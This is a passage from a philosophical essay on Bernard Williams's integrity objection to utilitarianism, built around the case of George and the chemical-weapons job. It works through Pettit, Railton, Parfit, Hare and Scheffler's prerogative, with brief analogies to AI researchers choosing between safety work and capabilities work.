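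George's rival could be a harder case than the slave-owner. Suppose he is zealous because he sincerely believes that nerve gas will keep his country safe, and he has built his life around developing it. In Williams's sense, he has as much integrity as George. Persuading him to resign would alienate him from his convictions, yet most people who share George's views would be glad if he did.

Marshall doesn't see this as a problem, because integrity in Williams's sense isn't a virtue. It describes how people are related to their own motives, good or bad. A utilitarian is also poorly placed to press the objection. Williams notes in his half of Smart and Williams that a strict utilitarian has to count a destructive person's satisfactions as a benefit, even if she concludes that the harm outweighs them. She could refuse to count satisfactions that depend on views she considers irrational, as Williams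 thought she should with the prejudices of a hostile majority. But then she must also refuse to count George's satisfaction in keeping out of weapons work, since by her standards his refusal is irrational too.

The example of the committed villain still weakens Williams's argument somewhat. If we mind George's alienation but welcome his rival's, the reason must lie in what the two men are committed to. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that developing chemical weapons is wrong, or at least that George's objection to it is reasonable. Integrity can then explain why that wrong concerns him in a special way when he would be the one committing it, but it can't show that the work is wrong. Williams gives a good argument against treating George's convictions as one more entry in a sum, but it doesn't establish that George should turn the job down.

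### Honouring a value and promoting it

Even if George's commitment is admirable, it isn't clear what it tells him to do. In his chapter on consequentialism in *A Companion to Ethics* (Singer 1993), Philip Pettit distinguishes honouring a value, which means acting in accordance with it oneself, from promoting it, which means doing whatever will bring about more of it in the world, even if that requires acting against it oneself. He imagines a liberal government facing a movement that wants to restore authoritarian rule and has a real chance of success. A government that honours liberty will let the movement organise, but one that promotes liberty may ban it, because people will be freer overall if the movement fails. Consequentialists believe that the right response to any value is to promote it, while their opponents believe that we should honour at least some values whether or not this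 promotes them.

George could either honour his opposition to chemical weapons or promote it. If he honours it, he will never make such weapons, so he will refuse the job no matter who else applies. If he promotes it, he will want fewer of these weapons to exist, or at least for them to arrive later. He will then take the job, because his rival would get further with them than he would.

Williams's argument applies to George only if George cares, at least in part, about not making the weapons himself. This is a difficulty for Williams, because one of his own examples of a cause to which someone might be committed is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare, and a person can promote abolition. If George cared only about abolition, his own commitment would lead him to take the job, and no utilitarian would need to persuade him. His rival's zeal would be one of the facts he had to deal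 with, like the size of the laboratory's budget, and taking the job would not threaten his integrity.

Many people's commitments do seem to be like that. A vegetarian who ran a slaughterhouse because the next manager would have killed more animals would be promoting his cause, if he was right about that, but most other vegetarians would still be baffled by him. Commitments vary, though, and a person may not know which kind he has until he gets an offer like George's. An AI researcher who says she is against reckless AI development may mean that she won't take part in it or that she wants there to be less of it, and she may not have to choose between the two until a frontier lab offers her a job.

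The two attitudes also require George to know different things. Suppose again that his work would bring a weapon forward by one year and his rival's by three, and that the post might stay empty if he refuses. If George wants to promote his cause, he should accept unless the chance of the post staying empty is greater than two in three, because only then would the expected advance without him be less than one year. If he wants to honour his cause, he needs to know only what the job is.

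Honouring a value is harder when it is unclear whether an act would respect it. Pettit objected that non-consequentialists tend to assume people can tell for certain. George can, because the laboratory exists to develop weapons. But a chemist who works on pesticides, and knows there is a small chance that an army will use her results, cannot tell whether her work breaks the rule "never make chemical weapons". If she wants to promote the value instead, she can at least multiply the harm by its probability. Safety research at an AI company may raise the same problem if a method for understanding one model also helps the company build a more powerful one.

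Pettit's main argument for the view that values should always be promoted was its simplicity. Non-consequentialists promote some values too, since nobody thinks that the right attitude to the safety of nuclear power stations is merely to avoid causing accidents oneself. They therefore need two responses to values where consequentialists need one, and they rarely explain why a particular value calls for one rather than the other. Promotion also matches the way people pursue their own health or income, where nobody thinks it sensible to accept less overall in order to honour the value. These are fair points, but simplicity matters only when two theories are otherwise equally good, as Pettit accepted. Williams argues that these two are not equally good, because a theory that recognises only promotion leaves out part of people's relation to their own actions.

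In a later paper, *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) argues that honouring a value is really promoting something narrower. Someone who insists on showing respect, whatever that does to the amount of respect in the world, is in effect promoting their own delivery of respect. Likewise, George would be trying to minimise his own weapons research. This makes his refusal sound rather self-absorbed, and it doesn't quite describe him. Suppose George knows that, unless he takes a six-month contract at the laboratory now, poverty will drive him to accept a five-year one later. If his aim were to minimise his own weapons research, he should take the short contract. But a George who honours his conviction might well refuse it and resolve to refuse the longer one too. Pettit could get the same result by narrowing the aim again, to George's not doing weapons research now, but it would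 be simpler to say that George refuses to do it.

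## Can a consequentialist have commitments of their own?

Williams's argument about integrity assumes that a consequentialist has to weigh her commitments against everything else whenever she makes a decision. Many consequentialists deny this, most famously Peter Railton in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984).

Railton agreed that there was something to complain about. In his example, a friend praises John, who seems a model husband. John explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, that he knows his wife Anne's needs better than anyone, and that marriage would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. This is all true, but Anne might be hurt to overhear it, because John seems to look after her for the good results. Adding closeness to his wife to the list of good results would not help, because the trouble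 is in how he looks at her. Railton thought that people who reason in terms of duty can have the same fault. Helen, who has supported a depressed friend for months, tells her that she deserved it and would surely do the same in return, and the friend may well find this chilling.

### A standard for acts and a way of choosing them

Railton's solution was to separate two views that people often confuse. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should make every choice by trying to work out which act would do the most good, then doing it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent came to choose it. Someone can hold the second view and reject the first, because thinking about consequences sometimes leads to worse ones. For example, a tightrope walker who reflects on the value of keeping his concentration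 is likely to lose it, and a timid employee who deliberates about whether to ask for a raise will talk himself out of it.

Something similar can happen with a whole attitude. A tennis player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He does so, plays better, and finds that he now plays largely for the sake of the game. He hasn't deceived himself, since he knows that he still wants to win and that he would have dropped the new approach if it hadn't worked. But if he caught himself thinking that winning was the only thing he really cared about, he would take this as a sign that his old attitude was coming back.

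Railton called a person who treats morality in this way a sophisticated consequentialist. She is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. His example is Juan, who is as attentive to his wife Linda as John is to Anne. Asked why, Juan says that he loves her, that he even likes her, and that doing things for her is almost a part of him. When his friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that nobody could have them if everyone kept asking who was neediest. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out, but admits that one can't always put one's family first.

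Juan usually acts for Linda's sake rather than to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he thought his life was not morally defensible. Railton called this the counterfactual condition, because it concerns what Juan would do in circumstances that may never arise.

Railton argued that Juan can love Linda for her own sake even if his love depends on a condition. The objection that he can't, he said, confuses how a commitment works with how strong it is. Juan is committed to Linda for her own sake if her needs give him reasons directly, without his having to connect them to a further goal. Other reasons can still outweigh them. Someone who loves both his wife and his child can't put each of them first when their needs conflict, but we don't conclude that he loves only one of them for their own sake. Against Williams, this means that George could hate chemical weapons for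 what they are and still be willing, in some circumstances, to set that hatred aside.

Railton also thought that people can give up too much to avoid alienation. We often form our deepest commitments when we are young, in a particular family, class or culture, and someone who never examines them loses some control over his own life. Autonomy requires him to examine even the most basic ones, though he needn't question them all at once or be forever detached from what he is doing. Railton pointed out that greater equality for women had disrupted the projects many men had built their lives around, and that this was no reason to prevent that equality.

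George's rival, if he has built his life around nerve gas, would certainly benefit from some of this inspection. George would too, and the older chemist's offer is a good occasion for it. But autonomy doesn't require George to do it as a consequentialist. He could ask whether he is right about chemical weapons, where he got the idea and whether he still believes it, without asking how much good his conviction does.

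### Juan's extra trip and Clare's child

Juan and Linda live apart and normally see each other every other weekend. One week she sounds depressed, so he decides to make an extra trip. The fare would pay for the charity Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage, and that Juan knows this but visits Linda anyway.

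Railton concluded that Juan does the wrong thing. But if Juan were the kind of person who would have sent the money, he would have to be less devoted to Linda. He might also be more cynical and self-centred, and so do less good over his life. In that case Juan ought to have the character he has, even though it sometimes leads him to do wrong knowingly. Railton refused to avoid this conclusion by saying that an act is right if it comes from the best character.

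Derek Parfit reached the same conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves him. As a consequentialist she believes that this is wrong, and people who freely do what they believe to be wrong usually deserve criticism. Clare replies that it would also be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, since a parent's love does more good than harm. She also can't make her love switch off whenever a stranger needs help more, because people aren't made like that. She therefore thinks that her act is wrong, but that she isn't a bad person and needn't feel remorse. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing.

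Parfit rejected the simpler view that an act can't be wrong if it comes from a motive that one ought to have. In his example, a criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed in an obscene act. The man should agree and make himself vulnerable, although he knows that the criminal will later use the film to threaten his career, and that he will give in and help with minor crimes. He still does wrong when he later helps with a crime merely to save his career.

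Clare's defence depends on the facts, since it might be better for her to give up close personal ties if she could do so without becoming miserable or useless. Parfit thought the world would probably go worse if everybody were a "pure do-gooder", always disposed to do whatever is best, but that it might go better if a few people were, because so few are now. He also imagined Clare having to choose between saving her child's life and saving several strangers. Her love may have done more harm than good overall, but she could not have expected this when she allowed herself to love him, and she can't stop loving him in time to save the strangers. Parfit thought this made her blameless.

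### Hare's two levels and Parfit's self-effacing theory

R. M. Hare, who read the cases of George and Jim as attempted counterexamples to utilitarianism, gave a related answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple, well-learned principles, such as "keep your promises", and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose which principles to teach and learn, and to decide what to do when the principles conflict. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias could do all its thinking at the critical level, but human beings make mistakes and easily find excuses for themselves, so they should do most of theirs at the intuitive level. On this view, a good upbringing would probably give George a strong revulsion against weapons work. If he took the job for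 sound critical reasons, he would still feel terrible, which would show that his upbringing had worked.

*The Alienation Objection*, an introduction to the problem from a utilitarian point of view, distinguishes Railton's view from the usual two-level kind. A utilitarian who follows a rule because she doesn't trust her own calculations has changed her strategy, but still wants only what a utilitarian wants. Railton's consequentialist acquires new wants, as the tennis player comes to love tennis. This makes her less like John, but it also means that what moves her can differ from what she believes justifies her.

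Richard Yetter Chappell suggests closing the gap between a utilitarian's moral reasons and her own by pointing out that total well-being matters only because each individual matters. She can then visit a friend in hospital simply to cheer him up, and this will be both her own reason and the correct moral one. This answer is attractive for friendship, but it doesn't help George refuse the job. If he cares directly about each person whom chemical weapons might poison, he has a reason to take the job and slow the research down.

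Parfit considered a more extreme possibility, that things go best when people believe stealing is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, and feel remorse whenever they steal. Consequentialists would then have to conclude that people ought to believe this instead of consequentialism. If the same were true of the rest of morality, and of everybody, consequentialists ought to ensure that nobody is a consequentialist, perhaps by hypnotising everyone and raising the next generation differently. Parfit called such a theory self-effacing.

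Parfit denied that consequentialism would be false if it were self-effacing. Suppose that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes sure that anyone who believes it acts badly by its standards. People would then be better off not believing the best theory, but it would still be the best theory. Parfit doubted, however, that consequentialism is completely self-effacing. If everyone forgot it, nobody would have a reason to revise the new morality when circumstances changed and it began, say, to make nuclear war more likely. He thought that, at most, the majority should believe something else while a few remained consequentialists and kept the evidence of what had happened.

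### Williams on motives and secrecy

Williams had already attacked this kind of reply in his half of Smart and Williams, because Smart had tried a modest version of it. Smart said that utilitarianism is a doctrine about which acts are right, and that utilitarians can still value spontaneity and use rules of thumb. Williams asked what purpose a utilitarian could have in saying which acts are right. He argued that utilitarians care about the future and see little point in regretting the past, so the purpose must be to help people decide what to do. But if the right act is the one with the best consequences, people deciding what to do should ask which act that is. The doctrine therefore makes a claim about how people should think, as well as about which acts are right.

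A consequentialist can't avoid the difficulty by following rules of thumb. Williams compared this to a business letting a loss-making transaction go through because stopping to deal with it would cost more than the loss. This is sensible until someone looks into the transaction, after which accepting the loss saves nothing. Likewise, George can no longer save himself the trouble of thinking about weapons jobs, because the older chemist has made him consider one and told him what will happen if he refuses.

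This is a good argument against Smart, but a weaker one against Railton. People follow a rule of thumb to save time, so they lose that reason for following it once they have spent the time. Juan is protecting his devotion to Linda. To be the sort of husband who sends the money once he knows about the well, he would have to be less devoted to her all the time, and noticing the well doesn't change that.

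Williams also thought that nobody can be truly spontaneous while reassuring himself that his spontaneity is for the best. Juan reassures himself only if someone asks. The harder question is what he means when he buys his ticket and admits that the trip is wrong, since the admission doesn't change what he does. Railton answered that "wrong" here means only that a better act was available. It doesn't imply that the trip has no merit or that Juan deserves blame. The standard would still guide Juan when he thinks about what sort of person to be. This is coherent, but many people mean more than this by "wrong".

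Williams's other objection was about secrecy. If most people ought not to think as utilitarians, but a few ought to, the few will be managing everybody else's beliefs. He compared them to colonial administrators, and argued that they would very probably need coercion or severe political restrictions to stay in power. He allowed that an unequal society can be fairly decent as long as nobody in it has realised that things could be different. A utilitarian elite could never have this innocence, because it would know it was deliberately shaping other people's attitudes.

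Williams thought, for a practical reason, that utilitarians might have to discourage utilitarian thinking. A utilitarian is always prepared to do the least bad thing that will prevent something worse. An opponent who knows this can keep raising the stakes, and the utilitarian will have to go further each time. Limiting such conflicts takes people who can be relied on to stop short of what the calculation requires. But if utilitarians accept this and discourage utilitarian thinking until nobody thinks that way, Williams wrote, "utilitarianism's fate is to usher itself from the scene". He thought the view that remained was not worth calling utilitarianism.

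Parfit found this puzzling, since a theory on which all our motives and beliefs ought to be the ones that have the best effects still sets a definite and thoroughly consequentialist standard. He agreed that nobody could welcome a morality that has to be kept secret, but he didn't take this as evidence against it. He thought that whether the need for secrecy counts against a theory depends on what morality is. If moral theories are true or false in a straightforward way, a true one might be better hidden. If people make morality together, they must be able to acknowledge it openly to one another, so a self-effacing theory fails. Parfit left the choice open. The objection hardly applies to Juan, because he hides nothing. When his friend asks how his marriage fits with his principles, he explains, and he could give Linda the same explanation.

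### Would Juan leave Linda?

Linda might still worry about the counterfactual condition. Cocking and Oakley (1995) argued in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation* that Railton moved the consequentialist standard out of Juan's motives without removing the problem, because relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them. Two business associates may enjoy each other's company, but they aren't close friends if each would drop the other once the business dried up. Similarly, Juan may act from real affection every day and still have the wrong sort of relationship with Linda if he stands ready to leave her whenever another life would do more good. Neera Badhwar (1991), in *Why it is wrong to be always guided by the best*, thought that this readiness was logically incompatible with valuing a friend as an end.

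Elinor Mason, in *Can an indirect consequentialist be a real friend?* (1998), replied that a sensible consequentialist won't be ready to drop her friends if that readiness would spoil her friendships and friendships are worth having. She should have a general disposition towards friendship and apply Railton's condition to that, instead of to each friend in turn. She would then give up that disposition only in bizarre circumstances. Mason's example is a man with a disease that makes him violent and a compulsive liar, who would do better to have no friends.

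Robert Card (2004) agrees that consequentialists can have friends but thinks this reply is too rigid. Suppose a friend is drawing me into crime and drug use, and I can't help him by staying. On Mason's account, I could drop him only by giving up friendship altogether. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, adds the case of a friend who wants help embezzling from innocent investors. Woodcock thinks people can sometimes stand back from even their deepest dispositions and overrule them. A consequentialist should do this often enough to avoid indefensible acts of loyalty, but not so often that she can no longer be anyone's friend. He admits that this balance is hard to find and offers no formula for it. He also warns against setting it too comfortably. The American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader worked for the public good for more than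 fifty years with very few close relationships, and showed no sign of burning out.

Woodcock's examples also weaken the original objection, because they show that everybody's friendships have conditions. Most people would abandon a friend who turned out to be a swindler, and nobody thinks that their earlier friendship was a sham. Railton noted that Juan's conditions come from his moral character, which may be one of the things that Linda values in him. But leaving a friend for being a swindler is different from leaving one because a needier stranger has turned up. A consequentialist can make the second very unlikely and have good reasons for hardly ever considering it. She still can't say that leaving would be wrong if it did the most good, and Linda may reasonably mind that.

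### What a sophisticated consequentialist would say about George

Suppose George is a consequentialist of Railton's kind. He hates chemical weapons for what they are and doesn't normally calculate whether to make them, but he would try to change if he thought being like this did more harm than good. When the older chemist makes his offer, George refuses.

George may have good reason to be glad that he is someone who refuses, because a chemist who can't be talked into weapons work will also refuse when the person talking is lying, or is wrong about the next candidate. But if the case is as Williams described it, his refusal leaves his family worse off and speeds up the research, so by Railton's standard he has done the wrong thing. Like Clare, he could say that he is blameless, but not that he was right to refuse.

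George also has a harder time defending his character than Juan does. Juan's devotion does some good every week, which can easily make up for an occasional expensive trip. George might have the chance to develop chemical weapons only once in his life. If so, and if his conviction has no other effects, it does only harm, and he can't excuse his refusal by pointing to other occasions when refusing will do good. He would have to argue, as Clare does when several strangers die, that it was reasonable to become this sort of person before he knew what would happen, and that he can't change in the few weeks before he has to answer.

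Taking the job, however, would change George much more than staying at home for a weekend would change Juan. Railton allowed that, in rare cases, a single exceptional act might completely undermine a disposition that it is best to have, and that we then might not be able to call the act right. Several years in a weapons laboratory could well undermine George's scruples. He is useful there only because they make him slow, and if he got used to the work, he might become as productive as his rival. A consequentialist could therefore conclude that George should refuse after all. But that conclusion depends on a consequence that Williams's story leaves out and that isn't George's own reason for refusing.

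Juan can love Linda and believe that his trip is wrong, because love doesn't include a belief about which acts are right. George's opposition to chemical weapons probably does include such a belief, that it would be wrong for him to make them. Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Consequentialism and commitment*, maintains that a reflective consequentialist can be genuinely committed to moral principles as well as to people, without deceiving herself. She can certainly be loyal to a principle and feel revulsion at the thought of breaking it. But a consequentialist George who accepts the facts as the older chemist describes them can't sincerely tell him, "It would be wrong of me to take this job." He can say only that he isn't the sort of person who takes such jobs, and that it is a good thing he isn't. To believe that taking the job would be wrong, he would have to stop being a consequentialist,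 and if Parfit is right, consequentialists might sometimes have reason to want that.

Railton came closest to Williams in a footnote, where he accepted that doing right could require someone to betray a person or project that he couldn't go against without devastating himself, and that it might then be more reasonable for him to do wrong. So George's refusal might be wrong and still be the most reasonable thing for him to do. Scheffler's prerogative, the permission to give one's own projects extra weight, would let George refuse without doing wrong. Railton thought consequentialists could give people like George similar freedom in practice without changing their theory, but George would have to use it while believing that taking the job would have been best.

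## Is it permissible to decline the job that would do the most good?

Under the prerogative that Scheffler proposed, George could take the job or refuse it without doing wrong. Scheffler called such views hybrid theories because they keep the consequentialist claim that doing the most good is always permitted but drop the claim that it is always required.

They keep the idea that one may always do whatever would have the best outcome, which Scheffler found very plausible and thought explained why utilitarianism survives despite its faults. They drop the idea that one must. On their view, someone who gives up her own plans for the general good does more than she has to (a supererogatory act), and someone whose great ambition is to do as much good as possible is free to pursue it.

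### Scheffler's rule

The permission to decline needs a limit, or it would turn into egoism. Scheffler first considered requiring people to do what is best half of the time and letting them do anything they like the rest of the time. Each person would then alternate between being a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist. In his egoist periods, George would be free even to kill a rival. The rule would also do little to protect his integrity, since he might be free to refuse the job in June but required to take it in July.

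Scheffler preferred to let people give their own interests somewhat more weight than other people's. He stated the rule in words in 1982, and Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, complained that the wording was garbled. Taken literally, it compares a difference between two amounts with a proportion. Kagan restated the rule with a multiplier, M, and Scheffler used M himself in a later essay, "Prerogatives Without Restrictions", which he reprinted in the 1994 edition of his book. In that version, a person may do the act he prefers, P, unless there is an alternative, A, for which both of these are true:

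1. A would have a better outcome than P, counting everyone's interests equally.
2. The total net loss to other people if he does P instead of A is more than M times his own net loss if he does A instead of P.

Suppose George's family and the people endangered by faster weapons research would lose 50 units of well-being in total if he refused the job, and he would lose 10 if he accepted it. Accepting is the better act by 40 units. If M is 10, George may count his own loss as 100, which is more than 50, so he may refuse. If M is 3, his loss counts for only 30, and he must accept. The dividing line is at 5. Scheffler gave no value for M and called the mathematical precision artificial, but he thought almost anyone who is neither an egoist nor a consequentialist has to make a rough judgement of this sort.

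George has to pass the test against every better alternative, not only the best one. Suppose he could refuse the job and spend a few evenings helping the older chemist find a third candidate, less dangerous than the rival. George would lose 1 unit, and other people's loss would fall from 50 to 20. With M at 10, he may still turn down the job, but he may not refuse and do nothing else, because other people would then lose 30 more to save him 1. With M at 3, he may now refuse as long as he helps with the search, because taking the job would leave him 9 units worse off than searching, and three times 9 is more than 20. So George can more easily justify refusing if he does something else about the problem. The same goes for an AI researcher who declines a capabilities post and recommends a more careful colleague.

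The source of George's 10 units is less clear. In Williams's story the job would bring him a decent salary and a less anxious home, so he may be better off taking it even if he hates the work. If so, he loses nothing overall by accepting, and he has to accept however large M is, because M multiplies a loss of zero. The rule lets him decline only if betraying a conviction counts as a loss in itself, apart from how bad he feels. Bennett reads the permission more broadly, as covering whatever a person naturally wants to do, even if it is bad for him, and suggests that it should depend on how strongly he wants it. This helps George, who badly wants to keep out of weapons work. But even with the extra weight Scheffler gives his side, he would still have to measure the strength of his conviction and set it against other people's losses, which is what Williams objected to.

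The permission to refuse is also weaker than it sounds. Since anyone may do what is best, someone else might be allowed to force George to take the job even though he would do no wrong by refusing. Scheffler accepted this consequence but pointed out that using force usually does considerable harm. He also suggested that people who make promises ordinarily give up the permission to put extra weight on their own interests. If George had already signed a contract, he could back out only if this would do more good than keeping his word.

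### Kagan's objections

Scheffler based the permission on the fact that people care about their own projects far more than those projects matter impartially. A consequentialist can respond to this fact by counting a frustrated project as a serious loss when comparing outcomes. Scheffler thought it was also rational to respond by releasing people from the duty to do what is best. Kagan saw a good reason for the first response but none for the second. People often fail to do what is best, but that doesn't make it permissible. He suggested two possible arguments for the permission. Perhaps a demand is not a genuine moral requirement if people lack the motivation to meet it, or perhaps commitments and close relationships are so valuable that morality should leave room for them. He wasn't sure that either argument could work. The second argument is closer to Williams's view, though Railton would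 say that a sophisticated consequentialist already makes room for commitments and relationships.

Kagan's other objection, which several critics have shared, is that the rule permits too much. It depends on how much other people lose but not on who causes the loss. Most people think they don't have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be large enough to let them keep the money. But if M is that large, Kagan argued, a man may also kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, since the amount at stake for him is the same and one person dies in either case.

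George's job shows the problem without a murder. Suppose he has no objection to chemical weapons, and that the post will stay empty if he turns it down. The job would benefit him by 10 units and his research would harm other people by 50, so turning it down is the better act. But with M at 10 he may count his own gain as 100, so he may take the job. The rule that lets George refuse weapons research out of conscience therefore also lets him do it for personal gain.

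### Scheffler's reply

Scheffler answered that Kagan had compared sums of money and not how much worse off each choice would leave the agent. A nephew who murders his uncle gets the $10,000 together with fear, self-loathing and the risk of prison, and he may well lose the people he loves. He is probably better off without the money, so he loses little or nothing by leaving his uncle alone, whereas giving away $10,000 that he already owns is a real loss. A nephew with no conscience would escape some of these penalties, but Scheffler replied that not all of them are psychological, and that a murder isn't good for the murderer just because he has no qualms about it.

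This is persuasive about nephews but much less so about chemists. A weapons researcher doesn't risk arrest for doing his job. He gets a salary and a pension, his colleagues may admire him, and he never meets the people he puts at risk. Kagan needs only one kind of case in which harming others benefits the person who does it, and a legal job in a harmful industry is a common one.

Scheffler also argued that harming people for gain is worse for everybody else than failing to help them. If people routinely formed projects that required them to kill or injure others, the result would be something like a war of all against all. If people fail to spend large sums on saving strangers, the result is the world as it is, which is bad but not nearly as bad. He admitted that no single act has these catastrophic results, so a rule that tests acts one at a time would not account for them. Hybrid theorists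 might appeal to these results to justify a general prohibition on harming others for one's own ends, but he recognised that this argument needed more detail. It also applies better to murder than to weapons research, since people already take paid weapons work in roughly the world we have.

Scheffler's best reply was to change the rule so that people may give their own interests extra weight only as long as they don't harm others in pursuit of a less-than-best outcome. Under this "no-harm" version, the mercenary George may not take the job, but the conscientious George may still refuse it. Scheffler had held this version in his 1977 doctoral thesis, then abandoned it because he came to think that any reason for it would also be a reason to forbid harming people even when that does the most good, which hybrid theorists allow. By the time of the later essay, he no longer found this argument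 conclusive. Rules against harming people are easier to teach, learn and obey than rules that require people to prevent harm. Someone deciding which less-than-best acts to allow could reasonably exclude harmful ones on that basis, without having any reason to forbid acts that do the most good.

Scheffler showed that the position is consistent but left open whether that is reason enough to adopt it. Ease of teaching seems a weak explanation of what is wrong with the mercenary George. Most people would say that he is endangering others for money, and they might then wonder why endangering others is no longer wrong when it does the most good.

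The no-harm version also has a surprising result for Williams's original George, if developing weapons counts as harming people. It permits harm only as part of the best available option, so it forbids a harmful option that is merely better than refusing. Suppose George could do the most good by taking the job and then exposing the laboratory, but would go to prison for it. Taking the job and working slowly is then no longer the best he can do, so he isn't permitted to do it. He may still refuse, although refusing has worse results than working slowly. Scheffler described a case with this structure and accepted the verdict. People offered a harmful job can usually think of something heroic that would do more good than doing the job slowly, so this version would probably forbid George to take the job and work slowly in most realistic settings. That brings Scheffler close to Williams's verdict,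 but for a reason unrelated to George's convictions.

### Why restrictions look paradoxical

An agent-centred restriction would forbid the job more directly. It prohibits an act of a certain kind even when doing it would mean fewer acts of that kind overall. "Never develop chemical weapons" would be such a restriction if George had to obey it even though his rival will do more of the same work. Ordinary morality seems to contain several such restrictions. Most people think, for example, that it is wrong to murder one person to stop someone else from murdering five. According to Bennett, consequentialists tell people always to do what is best, defenders of a prerogative tell them that they don't always have to, and defenders of restrictions tell them that sometimes they must not.

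Scheffler thought restrictions much harder to justify than the prerogative. If it would be better for nobody to develop chemical weapons, it is odd to forbid George to take the job when his taking it would lead to less development. Saying that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to prevent harm only restates the restriction, without explaining why the first duty is stronger.

Scheffler's *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* traces the puzzle to a very common idea about rationality. If someone wants to achieve a goal, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal. People rely on this idea all the time, so they don't have to be consequentialists to find restrictions strange. An egoist doesn't face the same difficulty, because he never claimed that it would be good if everyone got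 what they want. *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* distinguishes Scheffler's account of the puzzle from those of Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, so solving the puzzle on one account may not solve it on the others.

Foot argued in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" that the puzzle depends on an illegitimate use of the phrase "a better state of affairs". In moral discussion, she argued, the phrase gets its meaning from the virtue of benevolence, as when rescuers choose between saving a small group and a large one. If justice forbids an act, the question of whether its total outcome would be better does not arise. So if justice forbids the work, George could deny that he is choosing the worse outcome when he refuses it.

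Scheffler gave three reasons for doubt. First, people seem to understand the claim that violating someone's rights would do more good overall, and this makes some decisions so hard. Second, one can state the puzzle without mentioning states of affairs, by counting how many times people will break a rule. Third, if consequentialists were talking nonsense or using words in a private sense, it would be hard to explain why their view troubles so many people who reject it, including Foot.

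A defender might say instead that the restriction gives George the aim of not developing chemical weapons himself, and gives nobody the aim of reducing weapons research in general. Scheffler objected that George would then have no good reason to obey the restriction when disobeying suited him. The natural reason to obey is that weapons research is bad from a point of view wider than George's, but from that point of view less of it is better than more. A defender has to agree that the research is bad and find some further reason why George shouldn't do it.

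Philosophers have proposed several explanations of why someone may not violate a moral restriction even to prevent more violations of it. McNaughton and Rawling, in *On Defending Deontology*, follow W. D. Ross in holding that what is right does not depend on what is good. On this view, George's duty to keep out of the laboratory need not derive from the badness of the research, so he need not break it to reduce the total amount of such research. They criticise Kamm, Nagel and Warren Quinn for trying to base restrictions on something valuable. For Kamm, this is the high status that people have if nobody may violate them, even to prevent more violations. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, argues that restrictions depend on the relation between an agent and the people who would be her victims.

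Steuwer's idea fits Jim well, since the man he would shoot is standing in front of him and has a complaint against him in particular. It is harder to apply to George, because nobody can say who his victims would be, and the same people may be in greater danger if he refuses. So this defence seems to give Jim a stronger reason to refuse than it gives George, although Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot.

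Scheffler left open whether restrictions can be defended, since rationality may include more than getting as much as possible of what one thinks good. He said he was sympathetic to ordinary morality, and he offered hybrid theories mainly to challenge its defenders to explain why people are sometimes forbidden to do what is best. That is much harder to explain than why they are not always required to do it.

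### What Williams needs

If George has a prerogative to refuse the job, the utilitarian is wrong that he ought to take it. But Williams seems to have meant the stronger claim that George would be wrong to take it, since in Smart and Williams he imagined readers wondering whether accepting could possibly be the right answer.

Permission to refuse a job cannot show that accepting it is wrong. Raising M makes more refusals permissible, but it doesn't make any acceptance wrong.

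Bennett distinguishes two stronger positions. One is that people sometimes have a duty to follow their own deepest wants at the expense of the general good. This sounds like Williams because it starts from George's commitments, but it might also give the rival a duty to develop nerve gas, if he has built his life around it, and George would lose his duty as soon as he stopped caring. The other is that people have a duty to obey certain moral rules regardless of what they want. A restriction on developing chemical weapons would be one such rule, and it would bind the rival as well as George.

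Williams did not propose such a restriction, and he said that his remarks about integrity "do not in themselves give solutions to practical dilemmas". He also thought that Jim should probably kill one man to save nineteen, so any restriction he accepted would sometimes have to give way. A restriction that gives way for Jim might still hold for George, whose refusal does less harm. But it would presumably give way for George too if his rival were likely to produce a weapon that killed a million people. Anyone who defends George's refusal in this way therefore has to say how much worse the rival would have to be before George could take the job, which is uncomfortably like having to choose a value for M. Scheffler noted that defenders of restrictions often leave open when people may override them.

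## Is refusal just a wish to keep one's hands clean?

Someone who doubts that a restriction on developing chemical weapons makes sense may suspect that George refuses simply to keep his hands clean. On this view, his children are worse off and the weapons arrive sooner, while he gains only the comfort of not having made them.

Williams discussed this charge in his half of Smart and Williams, though mainly with Jim in mind. If Jim won't shoot, a critic may accuse him of "self-indulgent squeamishness" for putting his own revulsion ahead of nineteen lives. Williams thought this a powerful accusation, and one that non-utilitarians can make too. They can even call such self-indulgence dishonourable, which utilitarians can't consistently do.

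He denied, however, that it gives Jim any new reason to shoot. If Jim doesn't look at the situation as a utilitarian would, his revulsion is not just a nasty sensation, like seasickness, because it expresses his belief that shooting the man would be wrong. He can ask himself whether that belief is correct, but calling him squeamish doesn't help him answer, because whoever does so is treating the feeling as a mere discomfort, which can't be correct or mistaken. If Jim does look at the situation as a utilitarian would, he already regards his revulsion as one man's discomfort and knows that it weighs almost nothing against nineteen lives, so the accusation gives him no new reason.

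Williams thought the accusation still unnerves people because most are at least partly not utilitarians. They rely on feelings like Jim's to judge what they could live with, and the critic asks them to treat those feelings as something that merely happens to them.

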